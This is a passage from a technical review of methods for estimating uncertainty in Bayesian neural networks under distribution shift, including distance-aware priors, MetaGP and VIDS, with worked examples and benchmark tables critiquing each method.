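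The probability depends on how much noise the designer adds. With $\rho = 1$, it is 50% where observations and random locations are equally dense. With $\rho = 0.025$, it is 50% where observations are 40 times sparser than random locations. Le and Zhi therefore treat the output as a ranking of locations and don't claim that it is calibrated.

They also argue that the probability rises with the average distance from the observations. This requires the further assumption that density falls as that distance grows, which is not always true. If half the observations are at −5 and half at 5, the average distance is 5 everywhere in between, even though there are no observations at 0.

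The derivation covers only the area where the random locations fall. Far outside it, no reference point is nearby, so all the classifier's inputs approach zero. In the model as Le and Zhi write it, every class then gets the same probability. On a map with two ordinary classes, the "uncertain" class gets only 1/3.

The experiments mostly measured map quality and speed. On five two-dimensional maps, ContraMap was about as accurate as a Bayesian method but trained in 2 to 3 seconds instead of 288 to 790. On outdoor laser scans, adding the extra class raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.81 to 0.84. ContraMap reconstructed a cluttered tabletop scene in 4 seconds, compared with 230 for a Bayesian method of similar accuracy. Le and Zhi show pictures in which uncertainty is high in hidden and unobserved areas, but they don't score the uncertainty or test it under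 distribution shift.

Even in these small spaces, too much noise harmed the tabletop maps, so Le and Zhi cut it to 2.5% of the training data and placed it mainly near objects. The noise is then no longer uniform, and the derivation no longer guarantees high uncertainty far from the objects. They report that the choice of noise can strongly affect both the map and its uncertainty.

### Changing the chosen inputs

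As with noise contrastive priors, the loss in these methods doesn't guarantee high uncertainty away from the chosen inputs. *laplax* (2025), which describes software for approximating posteriors, therefore recommends context points that span the region where the network will make predictions. In a room ten metres square, 10,000 points can be spaced ten centimetres apart. But there are about $10^{236}$ possible black-and-white images the size of an MNIST digit, so the chosen images are only a tiny sample.

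To test how much the sample of outside data matters, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, trained prior networks on MNIST with either uniform noise or FashionMNIST as the sample. They tested how well the networks detected FashionMNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They repeated the test with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, as might happen if someone forgot to rescale them. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1 is perfect.

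| Outside data in training | KMNIST | FashionMNIST | KMNIST, unscaled | FashionMNIST, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| None (Posterior Network) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on clothes made the network detect clothes perfectly and Japanese characters somewhat better. It also improved detection of unscaled clothes, but not of unscaled characters, even though those characters are very far from normal digits.

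Using real photographs as outside data can also fail. In their 2019 paper, Malinin and Gales trained a prior network on CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet as the outside data. It detected LSUN scene photographs with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.856 for an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was only 0.578, compared with 0.765 for the ensemble. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the classifier's limited accuracy and the choice of outside data. One possible reason is that the network learned to recognise traces of how the TinyImageNet pictures were prepared, such as resizing. CIFAR-10 would lack these traces because it was made in the same way as CIFAR-100.

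But the chosen inputs don't have to match the test inputs closely. Inputs from CIFAR-100 made FSVI much better at detecting house numbers, although CIFAR-100 contains none. For networks trained on FashionMNIST, Rudner and colleagues found that changing the context points from single-colour images to KMNIST raised the AUROC from 0.962 to 0.998 on MNIST digits and from 0.950 to 0.973 on letters in various fonts. It's still hard to know in advance which outside data will help. Rudner and colleagues selected settings, including the source of the context points, by likelihood on held-out training data, which doesn't measure how well a choice works under shift.

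Unlabelled examples of the actual shift are a safer choice, but they only help with a shift that someone has already observed. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025), which trains one network to estimate how much an ensemble would disagree, also needs context data. Reusing the training inputs as context worked well, and using unlabelled inputs from the test distribution often improved the uncertainty estimates further.

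The Posterior Network in the table avoids outside inputs altogether. It reduces each image to a few features and estimates the density $p(z \mid c)$ of each class's training examples at the features $z$. With $N_c$ training examples in class $c$, the concentrations are

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\,p(z \mid c)$$

A density has to integrate to one, so it can't be high everywhere, and where it is close to zero the Dirichlet is nearly flat. But the density is over features rather than images, so if the network gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, the prediction will still be confident. With a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, Charpentier and colleagues measured a score of 0.78 for detecting house numbers, which is far from perfect but much better than the 0.49 of a prior network trained with noise.

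## Weight priors that change with the input: Gaussian-process and distance-aware priors

Prior networks and function-space variational inference control what a network predicts at chosen out-of-distribution inputs. Two other methods make the weight distribution depend on the input, so that the weights can be well determined near the training data and uncertain elsewhere. One builds this dependence into the model before training, and the other adds it to a trained BNN. Both detected out-of-distribution images well in small benchmarks. There is much less evidence on how well they predict under covariate shift. In tests of related methods, closeness to the training data was often a poor indicator of whether a prediction was correct.

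### A Gaussian process that generates the weights

An isotropic Gaussian prior draws every weight separately. Karaletsos and Bui (2020), in *Hierarchical Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Neural Network Weights*, instead give each unit of the network a short random vector and let a single function turn these vectors into weights. If units $i$ and $j$ have vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$, the weight between them is

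$$w_{ij} = f(z_i, z_j) + \text{noise}, \qquad z_i \sim N(0, I), \qquad f \sim \mathcal{GP}(0, k_w)$$

The function $f$ comes from a Gaussian process, whose kernel sets how strongly any two weights vary together. It does so by comparing the pairs of vectors behind them:

$$k_w(c, c') = \sigma_k^2 \exp\Big(-\sum_d \frac{(c_d - c'_d)^2}{2\ell_d^2}\Big), \qquad c = (z_i, z_j)$$

The length-scales $\ell_d$ determine how different two pairs must be before their weights become unrelated. Karaletsos and Bui call this prior MetaGP. It is compact because two layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them but only 200 vectors.

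For example, take a network with one input unit and three hidden units, A, B and C. Let each vector be a single number, 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 3 for C, with the variance and length-scales set to 1 and no noise. The weights from the input to A and B then have a correlation of 0.88, and those to A and C a correlation of 0.01. A and B will respond to the input in much the same way, while C can respond quite differently. Because the vectors are random, the prior doesn't fix in advance which units will be alike.

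### Letting the weights vary with the input

A network drawn from MetaGP still uses the same weights for every input. In a second version, MetaGP-local, Karaletsos and Bui multiply the kernel by another one that compares inputs:

$$k_{\text{local}} = k_w(c, c')\; k_{\text{aux}}(x, x')$$

Each weight is now a function of the input. Let $k_{\text{aux}}$ have the same form as $k_w$, with a length-scale of 1, and suppose we learn from the training data that the weight from the input to A is 2 at $x = 1$. The table gives the distribution of this weight at two inputs near $x = 1$ and two far from it.

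| Input | Correlation with the weight at $x = 1$ | Expected weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.995 | 1.99 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

At $x = 4$ and $x = 5$ the weight returns to its prior, as if the network had seen no data. Its values at these two inputs still have a correlation of 0.61, so the network's function remains smooth there. The data also inform the weight into B, whose value at $x = 1.1$ has a correlation of 0.88 with A's weight at $x = 1$.

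Other kernels encode different assumptions about how the weights vary with the input. With a periodic kernel, the weights at inputs a whole number of periods apart are highly correlated, so the weights repeat as the input increases. For high-dimensional inputs, such as images, the model learns to project each input to a few numbers and applies the kernel to those.

### Fitting the model

With 10,000 weights and 60,000 training images, MetaGP-local has 600 million weight values, far too many for exact calculation. Karaletsos and Bui therefore use variational inference with inducing points, a standard technique for large Gaussian processes. A small number $M$ of learned locations, each a pair of unit vectors and an input, stands in for the whole function $f$. One training step works as follows:

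1. Draw the unit vectors from their approximate posterior, in which they are independent normals.
2. Draw the function's values at the $M$ inducing points from a normal distribution with a full covariance matrix.
3. Use the kernel to compute the mean and variance of every weight at the current inputs, given those values.
4. Draw the weights, compute the likelihood of the labels, and subtract the KL penalties.

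The penalties apply to the unit vectors, the inducing values and the projection, not to individual weights. The third step ignores the remaining correlations between weights, but weights that share a unit are still correlated after averaging over the unit vectors. The number of operations per step grows as $M^3 + |w|M^2$, where $|w|$ is the number of weights. With $M = 50$, as in all the main experiments, 10,000 weights require roughly 25 million operations, while sampling them with their full covariance would take about a trillion. New inputs need no further inference, because the inducing points determine their weights too.

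### Extrapolating a sine wave

Karaletsos and Bui trained several models on 100 points from a sine wave and tested them between the training points and beyond the training range. The results are averages over five runs.

| Model | RMSE, between | RMSE, beyond | NLL, between | NLL, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN, mean-field | 0.17 | 3.51 | −0.04 | 88.1 |
| BNN, HMC | 0.12 | 4.34 | −0.69 | 11.0 |
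| MetaGP | 0.24 | 2.59 | 0.08 | 5.86 |
| MetaGP-local, squared-exponential | 0.11 | 0.74 | −0.80 | 1.50 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential | 0.11 | 0.55 | −0.81 | 0.75 |
| MetaGP-local, periodic | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.76 | −0.69 |
| Gaussian process, periodic | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.80 | −0.83 |

Most of the improvement comes from the input kernel. Without this kernel, MetaGP extrapolated somewhat better than the ordinary BNNs but fitted the region with training data worse. The standard prior extrapolated badly even with HMC, so better inference would not have fixed the problem.

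The periodic version did well because Karaletsos and Bui had built the function's repetition into the prior. The squared-exponential version is a fairer test of uncertainty, but its predictions fall back towards zero far from the data, which suits a sine wave because its average is zero. The error would have been much larger on a steep straight line.

An ordinary Gaussian process with the same kernel was at least as good as the network in every column. The network has an advantage when the kernel is wrong. On a series with both a seasonal pattern and a trend, a Gaussian process with only a periodic kernel missed the trend, but MetaGP-local with the same input kernel captured it.

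### Foreign images and a two-number projection

For MNIST, Karaletsos and Bui used a network with one hidden layer and applied the input kernel only to the last layer, after projecting each image to two numbers. They counted how many non-digit images received confident predictions, testing clothes, Japanese characters, letters in various fonts and two kinds of random noise. On most of these sets, MetaGP and MetaGP-local did better than MAP, mean-field inference and deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. The exception was Gaussian noise.

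The image results appear only as graphs, without a deep ensemble for comparison. They also don't isolate the effect of the input kernel, because MetaGP did well without it. An active-learning test on four regression datasets doesn't isolate this effect either. In that test, MetaGP needed about as many labels as a mean-field BNN, or fewer, to reach the same error.

The projection limits what the kernel can detect, because for any one projection an image can change in 782 of its 784 directions without changing the two numbers. Dead pixels may be an exception, since their projection weights should keep their $N(0,1)$ prior. If 100 of these pixels took the value 0.5, each of the two numbers would move by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. This might explain part of the success with clothes, which often fill the margins that digits leave black.

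### A prior that widens with distance

MetaGP-local requires a new model and a new training procedure. Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, propose a simpler change that works with an existing BNN. For a test input $x^*$ at distance $d(x^*)$ from the training set, the prior is

$$p(w \mid x^*) = N\big(0,\ (\sigma_0 + d(x^*))^2 I\big)$$

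The distance is zero at every training input, so training uses an ordinary Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and any standard method can approximate the posterior. The prior widens only at prediction time. In effect, the method estimates for each test input what the posterior would have been under a wider prior.

This can have surprisingly little effect, as in the one-weight model from the first section with ten labels at $x = 1$ that average 2. With $\sigma_0 = 1$ and a distance of 9 at $x = 5$, the prior there is ten times as wide. The last row uses a MetaGP-local kernel with length-scale 1.

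| Prior | Epistemic variance at $x=1$ | Mean prediction at $x=5$ | Epistemic variance at $x=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $N(0,1)$ | 0.09 | 9.09 | 2.27 |
| Distance-aware | 0.09 | 9.99 | 2.50 |
| Weight varies with the input | 0.09 | 0.003 | 25 |

The distance-aware prior barely raises the variance at $x = 5$, because the labels already determine the slope and the model still assumes that the slope is the same everywhere. MetaGP-local drops that assumption. The distance-aware prior is much better if the true function is a line with slope 2, in which case the right answer at $x = 5$ is 10. But if the function bends after $x = 2$, only MetaGP-local has a large enough variance to indicate that its prediction may be wrong.

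A distance-aware prior matters more where the data leave the weights unconstrained. In the two-weight model with ten points at $(1, 1)$, making the prior ten times wider raises the epistemic variance at $(1, -1)$ from 2 to 200. The empirical covariance prior shrinks the weights in directions the data leave unconstrained, so that the network keeps classifying corrupted images correctly, whereas a distance-aware prior enlarges them so that its predictions become uncertain. Which prior is better depends on whether the network should classify unusual inputs or flag them.

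### Which distance?

Detommaso and colleagues measure distance to the nearest training example, using the features $h(x)$ in the last hidden layer of a trained network:

$$d(x^*) = e^{\phi}\,\min_i \|h(x^*) - h(x_i)\|$$

The number $\phi$ sets the scale. Using the distance to the nearest example is sensible. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) follows earlier work in formally defining distance awareness so that uncertainty depends on the *average* squared distance to the training data. If half the data lie at −5 and half at 5, this average is 25 at zero and 50 at either cluster, so a model that satisfied the definition would be more certain in the empty middle than at the data. The distance to the nearest example is 5 in the middle and 0 at the clusters. Detommaso and colleagues tested nearly this case, with two clusters centred on −5 and 5, and their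 method made predictions less certain both between the clusters and beyond them.

As with Posterior Network, an unfamiliar image may have the same features as a familiar one, and then the prior doesn't widen. Detommaso and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

In Detommaso and colleagues' account, people usually normalise inputs and remove outliers because an ordinary prior ignores the inputs, so the inputs have to be adjusted until one distribution of weights suits them all. They object to the assumption that the weights are independent of the inputs, because it stops the distribution of weights from being wider for some inputs than for others. Some kinds of normalisation also remove cues to distance. Dividing each image by its own brightest pixel makes a dim photograph identical to a bright one, so the difference in brightness can no longer serve as a warning. Subtracting the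 training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation loses no information. If the training inputs have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, an input of 5 becomes 8, which is still far from the rest. Detommaso and colleagues scaled their digit and clothing images to lie between 0 and 1.

An explicit distance measure isn't always necessary. In a toy problem with three clusters of points in a plane, *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) found that variance also grew with distance when a trained network was treated as a linear function of its weights. Such methods need no change to training.

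### Calibrating the distance after training

The scale $\phi$ is the only number that the method has to learn. Detommaso and colleagues choose it by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N^*}\sum_{j=1}^{N^*} \|U_\phi(x_j^*) - \gamma\|^2$$

where the $x_j^*$ are $N^*$ calibration inputs, $U_\phi$ is the model's uncertainty and $\gamma$ is a target. In classification, $U_\phi$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities and the target is an equal probability for every class. In regression, $U_\phi$ is the epistemic variance, and the target is ten times the 95th percentile of that variance on the training inputs.

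The calibration inputs should lie outside the training data but not too far away. If they are very distant, a small $\phi$ would reach the target, and the network could remain overconfident closer to the data. In the toy problems, Detommaso and colleagues generated points just outside the training region. For images, they used the misclassified examples among 1,000 held-out images from the training distribution, because mistakes tend to lie further from the training set. On CIFAR-10, where the network was about 95% accurate, this left roughly 48 images. Unlike prior networks, the procedure needs no images from outside the training distribution, but some of the mistakes probably come from ambiguous pictures rather than unfamiliar ones.

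Running a new posterior approximation for every test input would take far too long, so the method reuses the original samples and gives each one a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{2}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{(\sigma_0 + d)^2}\right]\right)$$

Networks with larger weights count for more as the distance grows. This technique, importance sampling, works poorly when there are many weights. Suppose the posterior gives each of 10,000 weights a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.9, with $\sigma_0 = 1$ and $d = 0.1$. If $\|w\|^2$ is one standard deviation higher for one sampled network than for another, that network counts about 20,000 times as much. One sample can then dominate the average, which removes the disagreement between networks that the method was meant to increase. Detommaso and colleagues acknowledge that importance sampling is unstable. They used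 50 samples for the digits and clothes and 20 for CIFAR-10.

### Results against the baselines

The regression experiments used five datasets and removed the middle range of one input from the training set, so the test points lay in a gap. On four datasets, the distance-aware prior changed calibration little compared with ordinary variational inference and often gave the same solution. On Naval, where variational inference and MAP failed badly, it greatly improved the likelihood. This is evidence from only one dataset that a distance-aware prior can limit severe overconfidence under shift.

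The image experiments measured how well each method detected out-of-distribution images, using one calibration per training set. The table gives AUROC. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and flags images whose features fall in low-density regions.

| Training set and foreign images | MAP | Variational inference | Distance-aware prior | DDU | Ensemble of five |
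|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clothes | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.906 |
| MNIST, house numbers | 0.924 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.914 | 0.931 |
| MNIST, alphabets (Omniglot) | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.952 | 0.929 | 0.947 |
| FashionMNIST, digits | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.949 | 0.967 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.906 | 0.909 |

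The distance-aware prior helped greatly where variational inference was weak. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the AUROC for house numbers. Its lead on CIFAR-100 is too small to mean much, especially as Detommaso and colleagues do not report the variation between runs. They also scored the methods differently, using the confidence of the average prediction for the distance-aware prior and entropy for MAP, variational inference and the ensemble.

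DDU did equally well without any distribution over the weights, so the FashionMNIST result may be due mostly to the feature space. Ranking the images by $d(x^*)$ alone would test this directly, but Detommaso and colleagues didn't include this baseline.

### May a prior depend on the inputs?

A regression or classification model describes labels *given* inputs, so a prior can use the inputs without using the labels twice. This is the argument for the empirical covariance prior. Detommaso and colleagues also argue that weights in a deep network have no clear meaning, so there was never a principled reason to assume that they are independent of the inputs.

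MetaGP-local is a prior in the usual sense. It specifies a joint distribution for the weights at all possible inputs, and approximate Bayesian inference then updates that distribution using the training data. Training also tunes the kernel's length-scales using the labels, but this is common with Gaussian processes.

The distance-aware prior is harder to defend. Its features come from a network trained on the labels, and its scale comes from mistakes on held-out labels, so in practice it depends on labels as well as inputs. It also gives the same weights a different prior for every test input, which Detommaso and colleagues compare to the observer effect in physics, where measuring a system changes it. Predicting several inputs together therefore gives different answers from predicting them separately. A group's distance is that of its most distant member, so one image far from the training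 data would make the network less certain about all the others. Detommaso and colleagues avoid this by always predicting inputs one at a time.

The prior also changes when a labelled example is added to the training set. In the two-weight model, suppose that the weight prior for the input $(1, -1)$ has standard deviation 10. A label of 14 is unsurprising under this prior, and Bayes' rule would move the prediction to 13.9. But once the example is in the training set, its distance is zero and the standard deviation returns to 1, so the prediction moves only to 9.3. No single prior accounts for both the original uncertainty and the update. The method may still be useful, but it is better described as a correction to a BNN's predictions.

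*Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (Haq, 2025) keeps the prior fixed at $N(0,1)$ but makes the approximate posterior depend on the input. A small auxiliary network takes each input and outputs a mean and variance for every weight. The prior has no equivalent of MetaGP-local's kernel, which links the weights at different inputs, and the training penalty applies only at the training inputs, so how uncertain the weights become elsewhere depends on how the auxiliary network extrapolates.

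In Haq's tests, variance usually rose outside the training range. It grew about as fast as the error on a step function and a parabola, but more slowly than the error on a sine wave. Even on the sine wave, ranking predictions by variance ordered them almost perfectly from most to least accurate. Deep ensembles' error grew less on that task, but ranking predictions by their variance sometimes worked less well.

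### Does distance predict error?

Detecting inputs far from the training data is not enough to identify which predictions are wrong. A model can predict accurately far from the data if, for example, a linear trend continues there, and it can misclassify an input that is close to familiar examples but across a class boundary from them.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested this difference in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, using methods that rely on distances or densities in the features of a network with a single setting of the weights. The test images were corrupted photographs, corrupted street scenes, and simulated drives in which the sun sank and rain increased. The scores below are AUROCs for separating wrong predictions from right ones, including predictions on unaltered images. SNGP is a network that roughly preserves distances between inputs and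 has a Gaussian process as its output layer.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Street scenes | Simulated drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU nearly matched or beat the distance-aware prior at detecting foreign images, but it did worse than an ordinary network on all four tests and worse than guessing on the simulated drives. SNGP beat the ordinary network on three of the four tests but never beat the ensemble. Making a network preserve distances more strictly didn't reliably help.

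Postels and colleagues explain that features contain much information irrelevant to whether a prediction is right. They advise against relying on feature distances alone when uncertainty has to track errors. SNGP was the only one of these methods to derive its uncertainty from its predictions, which may be why it did better. The distance-aware prior falls between DDU and SNGP, since it measures distance in features but uses it to change the predictions. Postels and colleagues tested neither this prior nor MetaGP-local.

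Later work is more favourable to distance-aware methods, although much of it again measures the detection of foreign inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the foreign set for CIFAR-10, *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.906 for a model that preserves distances, 0.810 for an ordinary network and about 0.87 for similar models without this constraint. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) measures distance to a learned summary of the training set and reports better detection and calibration than methods that need more computation.

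The best evidence that distance can track error comes from chemistry. *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (2024) compared ways to estimate a network's error in predicting the energy of a molecular structure. After calibration on held-out data, distance in the network's feature space matched actual errors more closely than an ensemble did across the full range of uncertainty.

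## A prior conditioned on the test input

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei use a classifier with one input and two classes to show why distance from the training data can be a poor guide to error. If the training data lie close to the boundary between the classes, the classifier will also do well on extreme inputs. If they lie only at the extremes, it may fail in the middle, because it never learned exactly where the boundary is.

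VIDS (Variational Inference under Distribution Shifts) uses a prior that depends on both the training inputs and the new input. In a standard Bayesian neural network, a new input doesn't alter the posterior. VIDS was more accurate than three distance-aware methods in small tests, but those tests measured calibration only on simulated data. Other researchers later tested it on heart scans, where its uncertainty matched its errors better than a deep ensemble's did. However, its advantage was no larger on unfamiliar patients than on familiar ones.

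### A prior that penalises confidence

The prior gives each weight setting $w$ a probability based on an energy function:

$$E(w; x_{1:N}, x^*) = \int \Big[\sum_{i=1}^N \log p(y \mid x_i, w) + \log p(y \mid x^*, w)\Big]\,dy, \qquad p(w \mid x_{1:N}, x^*) \propto e^{E}$$

The integral covers every possible outcome $y$, so the energy doesn't use the observed labels. With two classes, the integral becomes a sum, and each input contributes $\log p(0) + \log p(1)$. The table shows this contribution for a single input.

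| Logit | Probability of class 1 | Contribution to the energy | Prior density relative to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.39 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −2.25 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −4.04 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | −8.00 | 0.001 |

The prior therefore favours weights that assign equal probability to every label, at the training inputs as well as the new one. It has the same effect as adding artificial data in which every input appears once with each possible label.

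Each real label comes with one of these artificial labels for each class, so the artificial labels outnumber the real ones however large the training set is. If a certain kind of input always belongs to class 1, a flexible network would learn to give that class a probability of 2/3 when there are two classes, and 2/11, or 18%, when there are ten.

In practice, Slavutsky and Blei made the prior much weaker. The settings in their appendix multiply the KL penalty by 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and by 0.005 or 0.01 elsewhere, although the published objective has no such factor. A factor of 0.001 cools the likelihood, as if every real label counted a thousand times, and the 18% becomes 99%.

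### What the new input changes

The new input adds one term to the energy, and the effect of that term depends on what the training data have already determined. In MNIST, for example, some pixels are zero in every training image, so the training data don't constrain their weights in a classifier without hidden layers. VIDS has no separate Gaussian prior to limit these weights either. If one such pixel is lit in a new image, only the new term limits its weight. The logit at that image then follows a standard logistic distribution, so the class probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

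This is the greatest possible uncertainty, but it doesn't depend on how far the image is from the training data, and it would be the same if the pixel were only barely lit. Under the exact posterior, one faint speck would make the network maximally uncertain about a readable digit. The empirical covariance prior prevents this by removing the speck's effect on the prediction.

Where the training data do determine the weights, the new term can *reduce* epistemic uncertainty. For a continuous outcome, VIDS samples target values uniformly from a chosen range and averages their log-likelihood under a normal distribution with variance 1. If $f(x)$ is the network's prediction and $c$ the middle of the range, each input contributes

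$$-\tfrac12\,(f(x) - c)^2 + \text{const}$$

This is the same as observing an artificial label $c$ at every input, including the new one. The table shows the result for the one-weight model from the first section, with $c = 0$ and ten labels at $x = 1$ that average 2.

| Prior | Mean prediction at $x=1$ | Epistemic variance at $x=1$ | Mean prediction at $x=5$ | Epistemic variance at $x=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
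| Ordinary, $N(0,1)$ | 1.82 | 0.09 | 9.09 | 2.27 |
| VIDS without the new input's term | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| VIDS | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.22 | 0.56 |
| VIDS with the KL penalty multiplied by 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.001 | 9.66 | 0.02 |

At $x = 5$, the new input's term pulls the prediction towards zero and more than halves the variance. With the weaker penalty, the prediction at $x = 5$ has almost no uncertainty, although the model has no data there.

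Slavutsky and Blei write that their prior "naturally increases uncertainty" far from the training data, but their own illustration shows the prior narrowing. In that example, a logistic regression has a feature that never varies during training, so the model can't separate its coefficient from the intercept. Many combinations of the two are equally plausible until new inputs arrive in which the feature varies. The prior then concentrates around particular combinations. In classification, this can still make the average prediction less confident, because the prior favours even odds at the new input, but the sampled networks' predictions may differ less than before.

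### A network that outputs a posterior

Computing a separate posterior for every new input would take too long, so VIDS trains an inference network to produce one directly:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled data. Keep all but its last layer as a fixed embedding, which turns each input into a list of features.
2. Average the features of the training inputs.
3. Feed this average and the features of $x^*$ into the inference network, which outputs a mean and a variance for each last-layer weight.
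4. Draw several sets of last-layer weights from these normal distributions and average their predictions.

For each new input, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w; x^*)}[\log p(y_{1:N} \mid x_{1:N}, w)] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w; x^*)\,\big\|\,p(w \mid x_{1:N}, x^*)\big]$$

In words, the weights drawn for $x^*$ should explain the training labels without straying too far from the prior for $x^*$.

The resulting method makes predictions quickly, but like Posterior Network and the distance-aware prior, it can't distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one with the same features. The inference network's output for features unlike any in training depends on how the network extrapolates, as in Haq's Functional Distribution Networks. VIDS may therefore behave quite differently from the exact posterior in the table above.

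Slavutsky and Blei argue that VIDS, unlike a fixed distance measure, learns from data how shifts affect predictive performance. However, the objective doesn't include the label of $x^*$, even when $x^*$ comes from the training set, so training never directly tests whether the weights drawn for $x^*$ predict its label well.

### Artificial shifts from small samples

The inference network needs examples of new inputs, preferably from shifted distributions, but these are usually unavailable during training. VIDS therefore creates "synthetic environments". For each one, it draws two random samples with replacement from the training set and uses one as training data and the other, with only 20 to 50 examples, as test data. A sample this small often differs noticeably from the full dataset by chance, which imitates a distribution shift.

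A proposition in the paper says that, with enough environments, at least one will probably resemble the true shift. Divide the input space into $k$ bins. Let $p^*$ be the shares of the true test distribution in these bins and $\hat p^{(\ell)}$ the shares in the small sample of environment $\ell$. For any tolerance $\epsilon$, there is a sample size and a number of environments for which

$$\|\hat p^{(\ell)} - p^*\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

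holds for at least one environment, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

The proposition requires training data in every bin that can contain test data. If some bins have no training data, the appendix drops them, and the match is looser. Resampling can't create kinds of input that the training set lacks, so the guarantee covers changes in how common inputs are, but not new kinds of input.

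The number of environments needed can also be enormous. In one of the paper's experiments, 10% of the training images lack a certain attribute, compared with 90% of the test images. With just two bins and a tolerance of 0.1, at least 17 images in a sample of 20 would have to lack the attribute. The chance of this is about $8 \times 10^{-15}$, so a 95% chance of drawing at least one such sample would take about 350 trillion environments. Slavutsky and Blei used ten environments in each of 50 training steps, or 500 in total. The most extreme of 500 samples would typically contain about seven images without the attribute.

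Nobody knows in advance which environment resembles the true shift, so VIDS tries to do about equally well in all of them. If $\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}$ is the objective in environment $\ell$, the overall objective is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} - \tau\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathcal{L}^{(1)}, \dots, \mathcal{L}^{(L)}\big)$$

For example, an inference network that scores −10 in each of three environments has a sum of −30. Another that scores −4, −4 and −19 has a better sum, −27, but a variance of 50. With $\tau = 0.1$ its total falls to −32, so training would prefer the steadier one. (The original paper prints a plus sign before $\tau$, which would reward uneven performance. The later heart-scan study prints a minus, which must be what was intended.)

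The variance penalty is the only part of the objective that depends on how the small samples are composed. Without it, the objective is a sum over individual inputs drawn at random from the training set, and grouping them into environments makes no difference on average. Slavutsky and Blei don't report results without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

*Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026) uses real environments instead of random samples. The environments are cohorts from different studies for detecting colorectal cancer from a patient's bacteria, and groups of patients from different hospital units for predicting sepsis in intensive care. On the cancer task, its method did significantly better than every alternative except VREx, which adds the same kind of variance penalty to ordinary training. This suggests that the penalty is a strong baseline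 on its own, although the comparison doesn't test VIDS.

### Two simulations

Slavutsky and Blei compared VIDS with SNGP and two other distance-aware methods, DUE and density uncertainty layers (DUL). DUE puts a Gaussian process on top of features that roughly preserve distances, and DUL raises uncertainty for inputs that are unlikely under the training distribution.

The regression task was to learn the line $y = x$ from data whose noise grew with $x$. Training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5 and test inputs between 0 and 1. In the classification task, the probability of class 1 rose from almost 0 to almost 1 as the input went from 0 to 1, and the training set had no inputs between 0.3 and 0.7.

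| Method | RMSE, regression | Accuracy, classification | Calibration error, classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS | 0.068 | 90.0% | 0.011 |
| DUL | 0.081 | 90.0% | 0.018 |
| DUE | 0.110 | 88.0% | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 0.488 | 84.4% | 0.099 |

VIDS did best or tied for best on every measure. But SNGP's regression error is suspiciously high. It is worse than the RMSE of about 0.39 that a model would get by always predicting the average training label. In the classification task, even a perfect model would be right only about 91% of the time, which leaves little room for differences in accuracy.

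The paper also reports that only VIDS captured the right pattern of uncertainty in the regression task, where its variance grew with $x$. But in this task the inputs furthest from the training data are also the noisiest, so a method could show the same growth in variance even if it treated noise as lack of knowledge, or the reverse. The appendix varies the training range, but this doesn't separate the two.

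In the classification task, VIDS was most uncertain in the missing middle, as it should be. However, the same uncertainty in the logit produces the most variation in class probability near even odds. If the logit has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the class probability is about 0.12 at even odds and about 0.01 at a logit of 4. A model with the same logit uncertainty everywhere would therefore also look most uncertain in the middle.

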